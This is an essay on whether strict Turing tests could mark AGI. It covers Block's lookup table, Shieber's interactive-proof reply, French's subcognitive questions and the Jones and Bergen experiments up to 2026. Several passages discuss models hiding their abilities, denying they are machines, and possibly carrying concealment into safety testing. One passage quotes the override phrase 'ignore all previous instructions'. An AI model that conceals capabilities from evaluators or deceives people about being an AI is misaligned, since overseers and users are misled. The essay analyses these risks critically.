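Block began by taking human judges out of the argument because they can err. They may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, or be fooled by a simple program such as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Block instead considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". No actual test could fully establish that a machine has this capacity, but Block argued that even a machine that had it could be mindless.

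Block's example is a fuller version of the stored-reply machine that Shannon and McCarthy had described in 1956. A team of programmers lists every possible one-hour conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It always has a sensible reply, but it only searches a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it says.

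Critics can object that the list is impossibly long. Block estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and so 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. Critics could also define intelligence in a way that excludes the list, by requiring that a machine's memory or computation not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block welcomes this as a concession, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

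He is right about the definition. But Copeland's answer is enough for people who want a milestone for AGI, since they only need the test to work in the actual world.

### How long a conversation defeats the table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, developed this kind of reply in detail. He granted that Block's machine is possible in principle, then asked what passing the test can prove to someone who accepts a tiny chance of error. He modeled the test on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a verifier questions a prover until a successful bluff becomes very unlikely.

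In one example, the prover claims that two large networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it picked. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover has to guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes *k* rounds with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

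Shieber applied similar reasoning to conversation. Suppose interrogators draw *k* test conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine handles at least three-quarters of them sensibly. The chance that it got lucky and could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is below e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

A machine that relied on memory would therefore need stored replies for about half of everything an interrogator might say, and this store grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber used Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so *n* characters allow roughly 2ⁿ different texts. He roughly estimated that the whole universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. The replies needed for a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would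 exceed that limit. Under a tighter limit from physics, 10¹²⁰ bits, about 400 characters would be enough to exceed it.

The table below applies the one-bit estimate to tests of different lengths, assuming the two sides together produce 40 words a minute at five characters a word. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the lookup key need not include the machine's own earlier replies, because the interrogator's remarks determine them. The last column therefore counts only the interrogator's half of the conversation.

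| Length of test | Characters | Possible conversations | Counting only the interrogator's half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five minutes | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 10¹⁵¹ |
| Fifteen minutes | 3,000 | 10⁹⁰³ | 10⁴⁵² |
| Two hours | 24,000 | 10⁷²²⁵ | 10³⁶¹² |

The smallest figure here exceeds 10¹²⁰. These estimates are too low, because an interrogator can type strange things that rarely appear in ordinary English text. McDermott, who allows remarks of up to 500 characters, gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible opening remarks and more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branching points in an hour.

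Real short games can involve less typing, but even if an interrogator sends only four messages of 50 characters, the table needs about 10⁶⁰ entries. That is below the cosmic limit but far more than any computer could store. Five minutes of free questioning is therefore enough to exclude Block's machine, and the test doesn't need to last two hours for that purpose.

Shieber said that he had answered Block's argument but had not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. His threshold is also low for a test of AGI, because a machine that responds sensibly in half of all possible conversations could be useless in the other half, which might include most of engineering and law.

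Many possible programs also fall between a lookup table and a general intelligence. Block suggested that a hybrid, with a small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people would. McDermott answers that nobody has come close to shrinking the table this way, and that anyone who did so without spoiling the performance would have done serious AI research. This is a good answer to the idea that a trivial program could pass, but it leaves open how general the resulting program would be. A language model is far too small to be Block's table, but it may still depend heavily on patterns in its training text, and passing does not show how far its abilities extend beyond the kinds of conversation that the interrogators tried.

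Shieber's comparison also has practical implications for organisers. An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions, because a reader of the transcript cannot know whether the two sides rehearsed. An impressive transcript published by a developer is therefore weak evidence. Organisers also need to isolate the machine. Shieber gives a six-line program that would pass two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, so that the judges unknowingly interview each other. Rahimov and colleagues suggest letting witnesses use the internet, which would require a way to stop a machine from forwarding the judge's questions to a person.

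### What longer and more expert questioning can catch

Extra time and expertise help judges catch methods more practical than a giant table. Stock evasions are the easiest to catch. McDermott complains that recent Loebner entrants created zany characters, asked the judges about themselves and printed long prepared speeches to use up the clock. These tricks become less effective over two hours, and they fail quickly against someone who knows them. Computer experts at the 1991 contest could easily tell the programs from the people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that questioning that was not very subtle easily exposed the entrants of the following decade.

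Expertise of the wrong kind helps judges much less. In 1972, psychiatrists read dialogues with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program Kenneth Colby had written to imitate one, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. They knew a lot about paranoia, but a paranoid patient may change the subject or refuse to answer, so the program's failures could pass as symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of infantile autism that never responded and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. A strict test needs to limit such personas, or its extra hours may produce only more non-answers that judges attribute to the persona.

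Shallow knowledge is harder to detect. A machine may recite the standard account of a subject but go wrong when an interrogator changes one detail of a familiar problem or asks for the flaw in a plausible argument. Such questions can expose shallow knowledge only if the interrogator knows the right answer. Lay interrogators may even count real knowledge against a witness. In 1991, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human witness who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one thought no human could know so much about him.

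Longer conversations also give a witness more chances to contradict itself. A witness that makes *m* claims about its life gives the interrogator *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs to check, or 45 for ten claims and 19,900 for two hundred. Staying consistent was a severe problem for older chatbots, which could lose track of an interrogator's name within minutes. It is probably less severe for a language model that can process the whole conversation again before each reply. Such a model may be more consistent than a tired person, in which case checking for contradictions would mostly test how well it imitates human forgetfulness.

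### Whether anyone asks the revealing questions

The weakest part of the argument that a pass is sufficient is its reliance on the interrogator. Block's definition covers everything an interrogator might have said, and Shieber's calculation assumes a random sample of all possible conversations. Real interrogators provide neither, and lay interrogators spend much of their time on small talk. A thousand conversations about hobbies are excellent evidence that a machine can discuss hobbies, but Shieber's formula does not let us infer from them that it can discuss contract law. Because the result depends on who asks the questions, the test differs from the net on a basketball hoop, to which Dennett compared it in *Turing's Brainchild*. The net turns a delicate judgement into an indisputable result, whoever is watching.

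A simple model shows how time and skill combine. Suppose each question has a probability *p* of exposing the machine, independently of the others. The probability that the machine survives *n* questions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Jones and Bergen's interrogators sent about four messages in a five-minute game, so at that rate they would send about 96 in two hours. The values of *p* below are invented.

| Chance that a question exposes the machine | Survives 4 questions | Survives 96 questions |
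| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% | 38% |
| 5% | 81% | 0.7% |

A fivefold increase in the interrogator's skill makes only a modest difference in a five-minute test, but over two hours it turns a test that the machine often passes into one it almost never passes. More time doesn't help if the interrogator never asks the kind of question that the machine handles badly. Skill probably matters more than the model suggests, because the model treats questions as independent, while a good interrogator who notices a weak answer will pursue it.

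Expert interrogators are supposed to identify the machine, and the quickest way to do so may have nothing to do with its abilities. If they spend two hours looking for telltale phrases and the machine still passes, they learn that it hides its style well but little about whether it can reason. The Metaculus instruction to ask "interesting and difficult" questions partly addresses this problem.

A machine playing an ordinary person can decline even well-chosen questions about maritime insurance or protein chemistry, as Turing's witness declined to write a sonnet. Because the machine only has to match the human witness, it could pass with the knowledge of one fairly well-informed adult, whereas AGI would have to cover thousands of occupations. Organisers could narrow this gap by recruiting human witnesses from many professions and requiring the machine to play a colleague of each, so that it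 would have to answer questions about chemistry in one game and insurance in another. None of the published rules for the two-hour tests requires this. Barnett's come closest, but all of his experts specialise in AI.

### Searle's objection

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is probably the most famous argument against the test. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that the written replies pass for a native speaker's. He concluded that manipulating symbols by rule, which is all a program does, is not enough for understanding.

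Shieber finds the premise "too woolly to argue against", and describes an "Italian room" that converses brilliantly in Italian for an hour. He thinks it would sound silly to insist that the room was only faking. Searle's supporters would reply that this assumes the point in dispute. A benchmark for AGI doesn't need to settle the dispute, however. Searle grants that his Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at work that people do by exchanging text. Someone who defines AGI by what a machine can do may accept his conclusion in full, though it would matter to someone who wanted the test to detect consciousness.

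### What a conversation leaves out

A machine might pass a test with excellent interrogators and witnesses from every profession and still lack general intelligence. Dennett's city test works because cities with orchestras and Rembrandts tend to have everything else as well. Similarly, a person who talks intelligently about many subjects can usually learn a job and hold it down. This may not be true of machines that learn mostly from written text, which could be far better at talking about work than at doing it.

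Physical work is the most obvious omission from strict Turing tests. McDermott discusses a "Total Turing Test", proposed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a robot must be able to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how a human does it. McDermott doubts that anyone has worked out the rules. For instance, it is unclear whether people at the event would know they were judges, and a shrewd judge could identify the robot by noticing who never went to the bathroom. Such a test is unnecessary if AGI is limited to intellectual work.

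A strict Turing test can measure only part of what learning on the job requires. An interrogator can invent a card game and see whether the witness picks it up, which tests learning over a few minutes. But an employee also has to remember a manager's corrections months later and improve with practice. A machine that kept nothing from one session to the next could be a poor employee even if it passed every interview.

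Errors also do more damage in a long project than in a conversation. A witness who gives one bad answer in a hundred still sounds human, since people also misread questions and lose track of the conversation. Suppose a machine with the same 1% error rate attempts a project of 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If it cannot notice and repair its mistakes, it will finish correctly about 0.7% of the time. A machine that can repair them may do very well, but an interrogator has little chance of telling the two kinds of machine apart in two hours of questions and answers.

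## Could a general intelligence fail a strict test?

A machine that can do any intellectual job might still be unable to pass for a person. To pass, it has to imitate human limits as well as human abilities, and many of those limits have little to do with intelligence.

A language model can produce a page of text in seconds, so to pass a strict test it must pause before replying, and for longer before a long reply. It must also make the kinds of mistakes people make. Turing expected critics to say that interrogators would set sums and catch the machine by its "deadly accuracy". His imagined witness gives a sum that is exactly a hundred too low, as it would be if a person forgot to carry a one. A random wrong answer would be less convincing. Turing thought a faulty machine would probably give itself away by making the wrong sort of mistake.

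Ignorance is harder to imitate, because it requires knowing what the character would not know. Lay interrogators can mistake a knowledgeable person for a machine, as they did with Cynthia Clay in 1991. The machine also needs a life history. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that interrogators ask what the witness has been doing that day, where they live, what the weather is like, what is outside the window and what warmth feels like. Truthful answers to most of these questions would reveal the machine, however good it is at engineering or law.

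Recent progress in mathematics illustrates how a system could fail a strict test by outperforming humans. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Suppose an interrogator asks such a system and a human witness to prove a difficult theorem. The human will almost certainly decline, so the system should decline too, because producing a correct proof a minute later would identify it as the machine. Recruiting mathematicians as human witnesses would help only a little, since a mathematician might need days.

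Claude's proof does not show that Claude has general intelligence. Williams says the ability behind it may extend little beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. If Claude failed a strict test, nobody could be sure that this was a false fail. But Claude would get no credit for being better than the human witness at mathematics, and revealing this would count against it.

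However, a capable machine can hide an ability fairly easily. It can be told to act slow, forgetful and bad at proofs, and language models already do something like this when they follow a persona prompt. Such abilities would therefore make a general intelligence fail the test mainly when nobody has prepared it to hide them. Differences from humans that the machine doesn't know about are harder to hide.

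### French's argument

The psychologist Robert French based his argument on such differences in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify that a machine flies if they can never tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Their test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft and bats, and perhaps every seagull from elsewhere.

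French's equivalent of the radar screen is what he calls a "subcognitive" question, one that reveals unconscious associations. For example, an interrogator asks the witness to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French thinks "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a cereal because it calls up words like "ugh", "thug" and "blob". He thinks "Flugly" suits the bear because it suggests "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. Neither word is in a dictionary, and no one learns a rule for judging them. French thinks a machine would need a lifetime of human experience to react as people do.

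The interrogator first asks people from the same culture as the human witness fifty to a hundred such questions and averages their ratings. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and identifies as human the one whose answers are closer to the averages.

French argued that an organiser could not ban these questions as unfair, because nobody could separate them from legitimate ones. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses only ordinary words, but a good answer depends on knowing that children hide in piles of them. Judging jokes, lines of poetry and advertising slogans draws on the same store of associations, and French found that some of Turing's own questions did too. A test of general intelligence should cover skills such as making analogies, and he thought questions about those skills would always expose the machine.

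Even a text-only test can reveal whether a witness has a human body. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) suggests asking witnesses to press their palms together with the fingertips touching, fold down both middle fingers, and then try to move the other pairs of fingers apart. People cannot separate their ring fingers. A machine without hands would have to work this out from detailed knowledge of human muscles, although the quirk has nothing to do with thinking.

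### Can text stand in for a human life?

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed with French that the Turing test was too strong, but disputed his reason. He showed that a very simple program could extract humanlike answers from text. The program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly", it looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", and converted the frequencies to a scale from 1 to 10. Turney fixed the method for each question before running any searches, so he could not adjust it to get the answers he wanted.

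"Flugly" scored 1 as a name for a glamorous film star, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy and 10 for a teddy bear. French had ranked the three in the same order. The evidence is thin, since the film star's score rests on one web page and the accountant's on four. The teddy bear's score rests on 421 pages, many of them presumably about bears called Fluffy. People may associate "Flugly" with teddy bears in a similar way.

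A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, argued that Turney's program failed even on simple questions because it could not account for context or for how the concepts in a question were related. It added that a clever interrogator would identify the machine anyway. The complaint about context is much weaker against current language models, which do far more than count neighbouring words. Nobody seems to have run French's full procedure on one, with a polled sample of people for comparison. Still, the models' success in short tests makes it doubtful that a machine needs a human body and a human past to answer most questions as a person would.

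French's argument also conflates having an association with predicting one. A machine need not find "Flugly" endearing as long as it can tell that people will. Predicting such reactions is part of many jobs, including naming products and writing comedy, so a machine that could do all human intellectual work would have to answer many of French's questions reasonably well. But these jobs require only rough predictions, such as whether a name will appeal to enough customers. To pass a strict test, the machine's answers must have no detectable difference from a person's.

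### Why better interrogators make the problem worse

With enough questions, an interrogator can detect a very small difference. Suppose a machine predicts human ratings so well that it comes closer than the human witness to the polled average on 45% of questions, while the human comes closer on the other 55%. The interrogator names as the human whichever witness is closer more often. If the questions are independent, her chances are as follows:

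| Number of ratings | Chance of identifying the machine |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The 55% figure is invented, but even the longest list is practical, since a witness who gave one rating every seven seconds could finish it in about two hours. Such a slight oddity of taste would almost certainly make the machine fail the test, even though no employer would notice it.

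Informed interrogators add another problem, because they know the harmless habits of current AI systems as well as the serious weaknesses. One who recognises a pet phrase after three minutes can identify the machine without finding out whether it can reason. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, runs into this problem. It argues that a robust test needs an examiner with some expertise who is really trying to catch the machine, but then objects that even a long version would make the machine act human, which "obscures the key question of intelligence".

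French conceded that some intelligent people would also fail his questions, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities or unusual lives. He considered this irrelevant when the aim is only to identify the computer. It matters a good deal in a three-party test, because an interrogator who compares answers with human averages may mistake an unusual human for the machine, and the machine then wins. French's method is therefore reliable only when the human witness is fairly typical, which would often not be the case if an organiser recruited AI experts from around the world.

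### A milestone that may come too late

Forecasters ran into the false-fail problem when they tried to define AGI with a strict test. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) met to estimate when AGI would arrive. They defined its arrival as the moment someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who is in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and has access to experts. The system would pass if at least half the judges rated it as more human than at least a third of the human witnesses.

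This definition partly solves the problem of feigned ignorance. If the human witness can consult a chemist, the machine can answer a hard chemistry question without seeming suspicious, provided it waits about as long as a phone call would take. But the machine still has to pass for a person in every other respect.

Nuño Sempere, who contributed to the group's work, was bothered by this because he thought a system could have a great economic impact long before it could pass the group's test. *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023) is named after the test in the film *Blade Runner* that identifies androids by questioning them about particular emotions and memories. Sempere expected language models to keep telltale quirks, such as catchphrases, bland speech, ignorance of the latest news or trouble reading pictures made of typed characters. The image generator DALL-E 2 drew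 hands and teeth badly, but he liked one of its altered pictures enough to use it on his social media profiles.

Samotsvety acknowledged the flaw and told forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". The eight forecasters gave AGI an average 31% chance of arriving by 2030, and their median dates averaged 2041. These figures are hard to interpret as forecasts of the test, since the forecasters could disregard cases where a quirk exposes an otherwise capable machine. The instruction is sensible, but it removes the main advantage of having written rules.

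An AI system also would not need to sound human to break into computer networks or help someone design a weapon, so a government that waited for a system to pass a strict test before requiring safeguards might wait too long. The Riemann proof illustrates the risk of missing a change in ability. Williams reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A strict Turing test would have been a poor source of warning, because a machine does better on it by hiding its mathematical ability.

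The delay would depend partly on whether anyone wanted to remove the quirks. A company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to make it indistinguishable from a human programmer in conversation. A machine could also pass the test first and have little economic effect because it costs too much to run or because regulators restrict its use.

### Does the test reward deception?

Interrogators often ask a witness directly whether it is a bot. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland notes that the rules allow the machine to answer "No". A machine that told the truth would fail at once, no matter how capable it was. Developers generally train commercial chatbots to say they are AI when someone sincerely asks, so anyone entering such a model in the test would have to override that training.

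One reply is that bluffing in a game differs from ordinary dishonesty because the interrogator knows that one of the witnesses may be a machine and has agreed to be misled, as poker players accept that their opponents will bluff. An honest model might take part in an imitation game just as an honest person can act in a play.

This defence is good for a single game but weaker for training a model to win. To pass a two-hour adversarial test, a developer might run thousands of practice games and reward the model for inventing a consistent past, noticing when an interrogator becomes suspicious and concealing what it can do. A model that learned these skills might also use them outside the game, perhaps when safety testers tried to measure its abilities. Whether the skills would carry over is an empirical question, but making the test a famous milestone would give developers a reason to take the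 risk.

Organisers could lessen the conflict by giving the human and the machine the same fictional character to play. Both would then have to invent a childhood and a job, so the machine would be at less of a disadvantage for having neither. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager partly does this by allowing every candidate to make up a life history. Under either arrangement, the machine must still deny being a machine.

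### If only a pass counts

A defender of strict tests can admit that a general intelligence might fail one and say that only a pass should count. Copeland reads Turing this way. He compares passing the test to breathing spontaneously, which shows that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without doing it. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person, so he cannot have meant that every thinking machine would pass.

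A test of this kind can still be informative. Suppose 10% of machines with general intelligence would pass, compared with 0.1% of machines without it. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a machine has general intelligence should become 99% confident if it passes, but should drop only to about 47% if it fails. The test is worth running because a pass would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and a failure does little harm as long as people remember that it is weak evidence against it.

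Turing had claimed both that a machine that passed his test would be intelligent and that people would soon be able to build one. French pointed out that the first claim matters much less if the second is false. In his later paper, he imagines a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics object that someone might use a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Anyone who could lift the heavier rock would certainly be strong, but nobody can lift either one, so the test never identifies a strong person.

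The parable applies to proposals to prevent false passes by making the Turing test harder. If both pass rates in the numerical example were a thousand times lower, a pass would be just as convincing, but only one in 10,000 generally intelligent machines would pass.

Language models have now passed the short test, so the test French compared to a rock is evidently not too hard for every machine, though the two-hour tests may be. Whether a general intelligence would fail also depends heavily on the pass mark. Barnett's rule lets a machine pass even if half the judges correctly name it as the impostor. That looks too generous to prevent false passes, but it gives some protection against false fails, because a machine with one odd habit could still pass even if some judges spotted it.

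### Judging competence alone

Organisers could also instruct interrogators to ignore mannerisms and judge only how competent each witness is. The witnesses could remain hidden to prevent bias, as performers do at some music competitions. The machine would pass if the interrogators found its answers at least as good as the human's. It would no longer need to invent a childhood, make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic or hide an ability to prove hard theorems.

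This removes most of the causes of false fails, but it replaces the imitation game with a different test. Three imaginary witnesses show the change:

| Witness | Judged on resemblance to a person | Judged on competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proves a hard theorem in a minute | Fails | Passes |
| Gives sound legal advice in an obvious chatbot style | Fails | Passes |
| Chats convincingly and declines every hard question | Passes if the human does the same | Fails if the human answers well |

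The interrogator in Turing's imitation game doesn't need a theory of intelligence, because any difference between the witnesses counts. An interrogator who judges competence needs to know what a good answer looks like in every subject, and someone has to choose the subjects and decide how much each one matters. People who disagree about what AGI means will disagree about those choices too, so a test of competence brings back the dispute over definitions that the imitation game was supposed to avoid.

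Answers to French's questions could be hard to judge, because interrogators cannot tell incompetence from mere strangeness until they know what the machine is supposed to do. A machine that rates dry leaves 0 out of 10 as hiding places may have made an error or may only have an unfamiliar point of view. That rating would be a failing in a designer of children's outdoor games but would hardly matter in a tax adviser.

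*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the machine does a specified job. For example, it might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Nobody has to guess which worker is the machine, so the organisers have little reason to limit the test to conversation.

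## Experiments in which ordinary interrogators could not identify the machine

No one has yet organised the two-hour tests, but researchers have run many short ones with lay interrogators since 2023. In the earliest, interrogators could tell language models from humans somewhat better than chance. Within two years, they often chose the machine as the human.

### The two-party games

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a game online in which a player chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players guessed right in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time about people but only 60% about bots.

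Messages could have at most 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent four or five per game. The company gave its bots names, jobs and home towns, and fed them the local weather and the day's news. It told some of them to refuse factual questions, to be bad at maths or to leave if a player offended them. It also told some to make spelling mistakes, which many players assumed only humans make. In about 26,000 conversations that included a comment about spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time.

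The overall figure is just below the 70% in Turing's forecast, and players had less than half of the five minutes he specified. But they called their partner human in 40% of games with bots and 73% of games with people, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Some players pretended to be bots for fun, which may have narrowed the gap.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran five-minute games on a public website with dozens of combinations of model, settings and instructions. The main variable was the prompt. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 50% with the best. They took ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, for a human in 22% of games, and real people in 66%. The best prompt instructed GPT-4 to be "young and kind of sassy", to type mostly in lower case, to misspell words and to admit that it didn't know much.

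*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later, controlled experiment in which 500 paid participants each played once. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The title slightly overstates the result. If GPT-4 and real people had appeared equally often, interrogators would have been right in about 57% of games, which is poor but better than guessing. In a two-party test, interrogators can judge a machine human half the time and still judge real people human more often.

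That gap closed when the researchers repeated the experiment with students and a newer model. In the published version of the paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) reported that interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people to be human in 71%.

### The three-party study

A three-party game removes the ambiguity, because the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine. For their study, published in May 2026, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two conversations side by side on a split screen. After at most five minutes, they said which witness was human, how confident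 they were and why, but they never learned whether they were right.

Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt. They added ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona prompt for comparison. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games after exclusions. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

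| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, a rule that becomes stricter with more games. When given a persona, both models passed in both groups. GPT-4.5 also scored significantly above 50% in both, which is a much stronger result because it means interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person.

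The experiment included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. A machine could win 50% of its games because it imitated people well or because the interrogators were inattentive, but if they were inattentive, ELIZA would win 50% too. ELIZA won only 23%, so the interrogators could tell some machines from people.

Even so, 23% is a high success rate for a program that rearranges the interrogator's own words. Some interrogators may have been careless. Others reasoned their way to the wrong answer, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

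In the extreme case where all of ELIZA's wins came from people guessing at random, those people would account for about 47% of games. Guessing pulls every result towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. In that case, the interrogators who weren't guessing would have had to choose GPT-4.5 as the human in about 93% of their games. LLaMA's 56% is harder to interpret because it is close to the 50% that guessing alone would produce.

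### What the persona prompt changed

Jones and Bergen told even the models without a persona that they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the interrogator they were human. They also gave these models the instructions for human participants, a description of the interface and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73%.

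Some critics would credit the pass to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reasonably answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model without any would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt.

This result weakens the case for using the test as a milestone for AGI. GPT-4.5 passed when its prompt described a character to play and failed without that description, though it had the same knowledge and ability to reason in both conditions. Few people would call it a general intelligence in either condition. A developer can therefore move a model across the pass mark without making it any more capable.

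The results don't depend only on the prompt. With the same instructions in the 2023 games, GPT-4 reached 50% and GPT-3.5 only 14%, although the GPT-3.5 figure comes from 28 games. But a later version of GPT-3.5 reached 50% in the 2024 experiment with an adapted form of that prompt, and its difference from the more capable GPT-4 could easily have been due to chance.

In a much larger project, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 72,191 judgements from people and AI systems on captions, word associations, conversations and three visual tasks. They also found almost no correlation between a model's success at imitation and its scores on conventional performance measures. In the conversations, human judges correctly labelled machine turns 47% of the time. When Blenderbot, an older chatbot, talked to another AI, judges took it for a human 67% of the time, slightly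 more often than they recognised people talking to each other as human. These judges only read finished conversations, so they could not follow up a suspicious answer, and most of the models are now old.

Bergen drew a different lesson from the persona effect in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He thought the models could appear human but perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". On this view, the researchers supplied the missing ability, which is a bit like social insight. An experiment in Finland suggests that later models may not need that help.

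### Fifteen minutes

To address the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which each game lasted at least fifteen minutes. It involved 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The median conversation had 22 messages, about eleven from each side.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, while the interrogators had no trouble with ELIZA.

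It is unclear whether the extra ten minutes helped interrogators. Among online workers, LLaMA's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both drops are what one would expect if time helps, but either could be due to chance, and different people took part. GPT-5's result is even harder to compare with GPT-4.5's 76%, because the model changed as well. Within the fifteen-minute study, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

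In the games with a five-minute limit, interrogators facing LLaMA were more often right when the game lasted longer, which hints slightly that more time helps them identify the machine. But they could stop whenever they liked, so more careful interrogators may simply have played longer.

### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. Questions like Turing's examples, which involved chess, arithmetic and poetry, would have been unusual.

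The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, said other very strange things, or tried stock phrases for overriding a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". These tactics were rare in the 2026 study, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether they worked or whether more skilful interrogators happened to use them. A machine that obeys such a phrase has a weakness in how it handles instructions, which may matter for its reliability at work but is little evidence of the range of things it can do.

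Questions that expose machines also seem to become less effective over time. Asking about human experiences was among the more successful strategies in the 2023 games. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who did so were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. By the three-party study, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models were trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The studies used different formats and models, so the comparison is loose, but organisers of a strict test would probably have to revise any list of revealing questions every year.

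When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

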